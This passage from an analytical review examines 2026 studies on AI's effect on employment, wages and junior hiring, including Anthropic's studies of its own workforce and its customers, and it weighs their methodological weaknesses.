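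*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, looks at graduates directly. Among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, the share who initially found work fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This evidence is among the most relevant because it includes people who never entered the occupation they trained for. But the exposed degrees probably include computing, so the end of the pandemic hiring boom could again explain part of the fall.

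### Wages in exposed occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counted occupations with a score of at least 0.5 in Anthropic's data as highly exposed, and estimated that real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The economists conclude that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay rather than cutting staff.

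Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Suppose pay in exposed and unexposed occupations had risen at the same rate for years. If it then rose 1 percent in the exposed group and 4 percent in the unexposed group, they would attribute the three-point gap to AI. That conclusion is sound only if nothing else affected the two groups differently after 2023.

The phrase "6.7 percent lower wage growth" is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay is 6.7 percent below what it would otherwise have been. They estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 percent of a salary of about $72,000. Cutting the growth rate itself by 6.7 percent would have a much smaller effect, lowering growth of 2 percent a year to about 1.9 percent.

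The results by income are harder to believe. Edlich and Slok find a 24.3 percent decline for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, but no significant effect for top earners. Service workers hardly use Claude at work, so the highly exposed group probably contains only a few service occupations, and an unusual change in one of them could produce the result. Pay at the bottom also rose unusually fast during the pandemic's labour shortages. If exposed and unexposed low-paid jobs fared differently as the shortages eased, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

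The exposure scores are uncertain too. Edlich and Slok cite survey research by Bick and colleagues, who find that chat logs overstate generic activities such as editing and programming compared with what workers say they use AI for. Edlich and Slok take this to mean that their scores are conservative. But some occupations could also be misclassified, and then the comparison would no longer be between exposed and unexposed workers.

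The lack of an employment effect doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8 percent of an occupation (a share assumed for illustration), a 13 percent fall in their number would reduce its total employment by only about 1 percent, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The two studies do conflict on pay, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment much more than wages.

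### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. The estimate compares the current total of about 31.9 million with the 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

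This is a gap of about 4.5 percent, and AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate for seven years. Assuming slightly slower growth would remove much of the gap. If the projection had reached 32.7 million instead of 33.4 million, for example, the shortfall would be 0.8 million.

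White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general downturn is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the cause could still be a downturn in sectors such as technology and finance, which hired heavily when borrowing was cheap.

In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share had barely changed. This fits the studies of young workers, but the effect is small, and the industries that use AI most are also among those that hired most during the pandemic.

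### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic has studied its own workforce as a possible early sign of what other companies will do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the junior share of technical hiring was shrinking. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent starting in early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent.

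Anthropic may employ more juniors than before, even though their share fell. The company tripled in size, so if its technical departments grew at the same rate, 100 technical employees with 21 juniors became 300 with 42. A company that isn't growing could show the same fall only by employing fewer juniors, so the result would matter more there.

Anthropic's growth is another possible explanation. Now that the company is famous and valuable, it can attract experienced people who wouldn't have joined before, and it may prefer them even without AI. The study has two pieces of evidence that AI played a part. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Junior staff numbers also grew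 more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. The survey relies on managers' own explanations, but the comparison of roles is within the same company, so Anthropic's fame can't easily explain the difference.

By August, AI agents directed by employees were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so the agents' hours aren't equivalent to the help of six colleagues. Hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy, which beginners have had less chance to develop.

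Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing. A company that sells AI agents has an obvious reason to advertise how much work they do, but less reason to advertise that it hires proportionally fewer beginners. The hiring figures are therefore perhaps easier to trust than the productivity claims.

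Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers. Its *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude. Neely reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company planned to hire over 90 percent fewer reviewers after introducing an agent that checks documents against its approval rules.

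The companies aren't a representative sample of the economy. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose them for their range, and all of them had already decided to pay for Claude. Companies may also find it easier to tell an interviewer about jobs they didn't fill than about people they dismissed. Contractors, especially those abroad, were among the first to lose work, and a count of domestic layoffs would leave them out.

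Still, the interviews show how a technology can appear to help workers in usage data while also reducing hiring. The employees who stay get more done with Claude, and the company advertises fewer jobs.

### What users expect

The June 2026 edition of the Index included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated the most work to Claude were more optimistic about what AI would mean for their own work than those who delegated less. One might expect them to be less optimistic if delegation were a step towards losing their jobs.

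But people choose how much to delegate, and those with secure jobs or plenty of other work have less to fear from handing tasks over. The survey's sample also doesn't represent the workforce. Most importantly, someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude wouldn't have received the survey.

Another Anthropic survey found more worry in the occupations where people use Claude most. Workers in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the share of workers who saw a threat rose by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, the share would be about 10 percentage points higher among programmers, whose exposure is 75 percent, than among workers in jobs with no exposure.

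The two results can both be true. Exposure depends largely on the occupation, while delegation is partly a personal choice. A programmer may therefore worry about the future of programming and still feel safer than colleagues who use Claude less. That programmer may be right even if the company stops hiring beginners.
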